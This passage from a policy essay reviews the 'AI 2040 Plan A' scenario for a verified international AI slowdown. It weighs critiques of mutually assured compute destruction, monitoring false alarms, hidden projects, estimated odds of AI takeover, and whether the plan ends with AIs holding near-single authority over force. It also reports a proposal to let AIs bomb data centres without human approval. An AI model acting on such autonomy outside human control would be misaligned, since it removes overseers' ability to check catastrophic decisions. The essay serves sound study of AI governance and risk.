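He also doubts that the other side could destroy the data centres quickly enough. The cheating country would choose when to act, so it could disable the shut-off mechanism in advance, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the sites. Keeping each country's forces well away from its data centres abroad would help.

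He doubts most that leaders would go through with it. In a nuclear standoff, fear of retaliation deters each side from attacking. Here it would deter China from destroying American data centres, because China would lose its own in return. To prevent the cheat from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots that could build new ones, and then lose its own. By the late 2030s, these factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy. Future leaders might fear AI less than those who signed the deal, and companies would lobby hard to keep their property.

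Destruction might not even improve China's position. Countries would keep some older chips in storage, out of their rivals' reach. The United States would own about ten times as many of these as China, whereas before the destruction it would have had less than twice China's compute. China would therefore have to believe that letting the race continue was worse than falling much further behind.

A third power makes the arrangement harder to enforce. If Europe caught up and built some data centres within America's reach and some within China's, the United States could no longer shut down European AI alone and would have to trust China to do its share. If China and Europe cheated together, the United States couldn't stop them. The arrangement therefore suits two powers much better than several, although Plan A deliberately helps more countries reach the frontier.

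Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a mistake would be catastrophic. In the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983, people had time to doubt their computers' warnings.

Davidson would prefer to limit hardware. Governments would at first ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. The danger from a breakdown would then grow much less. The disadvantages are that better software leaks to hidden projects, and that AI built by adding compute is probably safer. Davidson isn't sure which approach is better overall, but points out that a government can start with the hardware limit and lift it later. It would be very hard to make anyone give up data centres once the world has built them and grown rich from them.

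*Additional research for Plan A* largely accepts that Davidson's objection deserves more work, and says a version that mainly limits compute might be easier to enforce. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, someone who had worked on the scenario for months estimated that heavy restrictions on compute could often provide 15 to 30 years without any attempt to stop progress in algorithms. That is longer than Plan A's pause, but still very short compared with the long reflection.

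### Too slow to act, or too quick

Davidson fears that nobody would destroy the data centres when they should, whereas Friedman worries about an attack that isn't justified. He compares the data centres to valuable hostages and says that, unlike missile submarines, they would not survive a first strike. A country that might lose its data centres at any moment has a reason to use them, seize its rival's or strike first. Striking first would be especially tempting if it could also prevent retaliation.

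Both fears can be reasonable, because an alarm about secret AI work would be hard to interpret. As an invented example, suppose there is a 0.1% chance in any month that a rival has begun a secret intelligence explosion, and that the monitoring system catches 95% of real cases but also raises a false alarm in 1% of innocent months. An alarm would then have only about a 9% chance of being real. If a second, independent check of the same quality also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 90%. Leaders would therefore want to wait for more evidence, but if Davidson is right about the speed of a breakdown in 2040, they might have only hours.

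In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn similarly contrasts a dangerous AI project with a missile launch, which radar can detect and which each nuclear power knows the other can see. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. A government might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China could gain by destroying both countries' compute. On Davidson's figures, the United States could also be tempted, since it would have far more chips left in storage.

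1a3orn mainly objects that the deal includes little on how the two powers would settle disputes before resorting to destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators think it is dangerous. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A voting rule would help, but each power would probably reject any rule that let the other win.

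Kokotajlo replied that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that open research backed by mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present race. This is a fair defence of the deal, but it is less reassuring about whether the deal would last, because two nuclear powers would have to settle the same sort of argument every time somebody made an important discovery.

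China may also see no need for such an intrusive deal. 1a3orn puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. Kokotajlo agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but said the United States would then have more. Friedman thinks the two countries might never want a deal at the same time. China would like Plan A because it gives Chinese companies access to American research and time to catch up, and many in Washington would reject it for the same reasons. Davidson expects the deal to reduce the overall danger but worries that its collapse would leave China strong enough to win the next race.

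Some risks to deliberation would remain even if the powers never fought. 1a3orn notes that governments would have physical access to most of the computers that run people's AI. If citizens did most of their thinking with the help of those machines, a government that dropped the privacy rules could watch much of the debate about humanity's future. Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, and says Plan A could work with stronger privacy protections. But the deal gives governments no way to punish a rival for spying on its own people comparable to the way they can punish it for cheating on AI.

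Even excellent monitoring can't make people act on what they learn. Someone has to decide whether missing chips are an accounting error and whether a company's evidence of safety is convincing. In the appendix on how Plan A might fail, regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee, and leaders approve dangerous work because they want it to succeed.

### The authors' odds, and a complete stop

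Plan A is compared with several other paths. Hamamoto gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each path is, and Eli Lifland's middle estimates of the results if the United States attempts it from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
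| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Plan B is the closest of these to early decisive action, and Lifland expects it to go much worse than a deal. However, he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and he helped write Plan A, which scores best. The estimates are most useful as a record of what Plan A's supporters believe. They think the plan is unlikely to happen, and even if it does, Lifland gives humanity less than a 50% chance of a great future.

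His 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A is also hard to reconcile with Davidson's objection. If the deal has a 48% chance of failing or becoming seriously impaired, but the chance of a takeover is only 28%, there must be at least a 20% chance that the deal fails or is impaired without a takeover. That is plausible if the deal fades slowly or breaks down early, but much less so if it collapses in the late 2030s and the next race takes a day.

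In the Plan S version of the scenario, governments halt all frontier AI development and ban research into better algorithms, while people keep using existing models. The agreement covers 99% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2030. AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows to less than a tenth of its earlier speed. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S and say it might be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so officials who don't understand AI would be less likely to get it wrong.

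They still prefer Plan A because they expect a stop to collapse within a decade or so. By then, researchers would have learned less about making advanced AI safe, since they would have had only weaker systems to study. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that a long stop gives hidden projects more time. It would also make hidden chips matter more, because a secret project with a million chips would matter little in a world with 60 billion but could be formidable if everyone else had stopped building.

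Davidson's objection favours a stop, because a world that had stopped building data centres would have much less compute for restarting the race. The choice between a stop and Plan A therefore depends partly on whether a secret project or an open breakdown of the agreement is more likely. A stop looks better if hidden projects are easy to find, while Plan A looks better if they are hard to find but the powers can be relied on to destroy each other's data centres.

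Some readers want a longer stop so that humans can become more intelligent and wiser, through genetic or other enhancement, before making any irreversible choices. One of the scenario's authors replied in the discussion with the AI Futures Project that raising the whole world's intelligence would be almost impossible within 30 years. If so, a stop would have to last roughly three times as long as the authors expect to achieve this.

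### Whether Plan A ends with a single power

The authors say they want a peaceful, multipolar world, and they describe one for most of the story. Countries keep their armies and point missiles at each other throughout the 2030s. By the end, nobody seems to worry that a reckless leader could start a nuclear war, but the authors say little about how that danger disappeared.

All nine nuclear states might agree to disarm or to put their weapons under AI control. But if each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of all nine agreeing would be only 39%. If any refused, the others would need either an almost perfect defence against nuclear and biological weapons or a way to disarm the holdouts by force. In both cases, the coalition and its AIs could overpower any country that resisted. Plan A would then lead to a unipolar world, reached by agreement and without a war between the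 great powers.

Alexander's account of the ending supports this reading in part. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy, but if one ordered a nuclear attack for no good reason, an AI would refuse. He also expects countries or companies to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to settle their conflicts by bargaining. Such a world could be multipolar in its aims and still have something close to a single authority over the use of force. Plan A therefore offers limited support for the hope that rival powers can share the world indefinitely, since its story of peace between human rivals covers about a decade.

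### A deal that may already be late

The scenario assumes that without a deal, AI research would become fully automated in 2030, and that governments act in 2029, after AI has dominated the 2028 American election. The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November 2026 said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down a great deal. The update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

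If they are right, a deal with the same one-year margin should already be in place. The election that makes the deal possible in the scenario would come after the event the deal was supposed to prevent. Waiting until 2029 would also make cheating more dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal starts deep into an intelligence explosion, because a cheater would begin with far more capable AI.

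Governments would have to start with very simple measures, such as a pause in training with inspectors on site. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop, and Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists much of the essential work as behind schedule or not yet started. Nobody could build a network of data centres in Mongolia and Canada by 2027 either, but this matters less at first because mutually assured compute destruction is meant to remove computers that countries build after the deal.

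The authors have also become more willing to begin a slowdown in one country. In August they suggested that the United States regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. At a Senate hearing in September, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research, and proposed cutting this to around 10%. He expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. MIRI's researchers are less hopeful about a pause by the United States alone.
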